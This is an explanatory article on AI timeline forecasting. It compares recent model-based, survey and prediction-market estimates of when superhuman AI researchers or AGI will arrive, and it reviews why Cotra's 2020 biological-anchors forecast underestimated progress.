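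In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate, if METR is right. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

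Lifland and colleagues get a date of mid-2028 by extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated. Neither estimate includes any further acceleration from AI. Their full model does, and its median is February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

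Other forecasters responded to METR's assessment. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. This is compatible with Christiano's belief in smooth progress, since progress can be both smooth and fast.

### Surveys and prediction sites

Experts who don't share one model give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts.

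The panel counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional in the top tenth on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. An AI that automated software engineering but did poorly in law or management wouldn't qualify. The panelists didn't have to agree on what limits progress, so their median can combine forecasts from people who expect a shortage of chips and people who think an idea is missing.

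The same is true of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its forecast for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why forecasters expected longer timelines in 2025. Training on mathematics and code had not made models much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, which companies couldn't keep increasing as quickly. Forecasters also doubted that faster programming alone would speed up AI research much. Better coding agents then made many forecasters more optimistic in early 2026. Both the panel's survey and these Metaculus forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

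### Why the same trend supports both a few years and decades

Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent time horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026, according to Naam. A forecaster who extrapolates from there has to choose how long a task AI must be able to do and how quickly the horizon will double. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the waits are:

| Required time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 24 months |
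|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 11 years |
| One year of work | 3.0 years | 5.2 years | 18 years |
| Three years of work | 3.5 years | 6.2 years | 21 years |

The first column assumes that the recent trend continues. The last assumes that compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, which also slows algorithmic progress. Requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the milestone by less than two years if the trend continues, but by ten years in the slowest case. The definition of the milestone therefore matters most to people who expect a slowdown.

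Most forecasters expect the inputs to AI development to grow quickly at first and more slowly later. 80,000 Hours calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period because until then the AI industry can take chips, electricity and engineers from other uses. AI could reach the required level within a few years, while those inputs are still growing quickly, but if it narrowly misses, it may need many more years. The AI Futures Project also attributes the long tail of late dates in its forecasts to slower growth in compute and the number of researchers later on.

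A forecaster can also believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that researchers still have to solve continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning. Yet Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he now expects AGI in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025. He must expect those discoveries to come quickly. Someone who thinks each could take a decade would see the same gaps as a reason to expect AGI much later.

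Some forecasts are too vague to compare. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 but, as Lee points out, doesn't define it. Even if we had a precise date for automated AI research, we wouldn't know when other technologies will follow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but argues that forecasters need to estimate separately how hard each later technology is to build.

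### How an earlier compute-based forecast fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on "biological anchors", which became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when growth in effective compute would make that much available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

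Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Critics had mostly attacked the anchors, one of which counted all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, but removing every anchor except the most plausible barely changes the forecast.

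The review describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra predicted the industrial inputs, spending and the price of compute, fairly well, but she greatly underestimated the supply of better methods. She expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 30 percent a year, and it tripled each year instead. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast.

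Cotra based her efficiency estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this figure, partly because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general intelligence. Later studies found that efficiency grows more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

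One reader of the review suspected that social pressure had shaped the forecast, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for efficiency, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that she had little choice because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time. The reader answered that Cotra later shortened her forecast through about five other changes to the model, which suggests that she had more choice than Alexander allows. The published numbers aren't enough to determine whether social pressure affected the forecast.

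A later version of the model by Tom Davidson, with updated growth rates, gives 2030 as the date for AGI. This shows how much one input can move the date, but it doesn't confirm the method, since nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. Alexander says 2030 fits current opinion, which is weak support because forecasters use much of the same data. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised the original model for using single values instead of ranges for important inputs. A range for efficiency wide enough to include threefold growth would have given early dates a much higher probability.

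More recent forecasts have also tended to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. But investment grew quickly throughout this period, so the results are weak evidence about who would best predict a slowdown.
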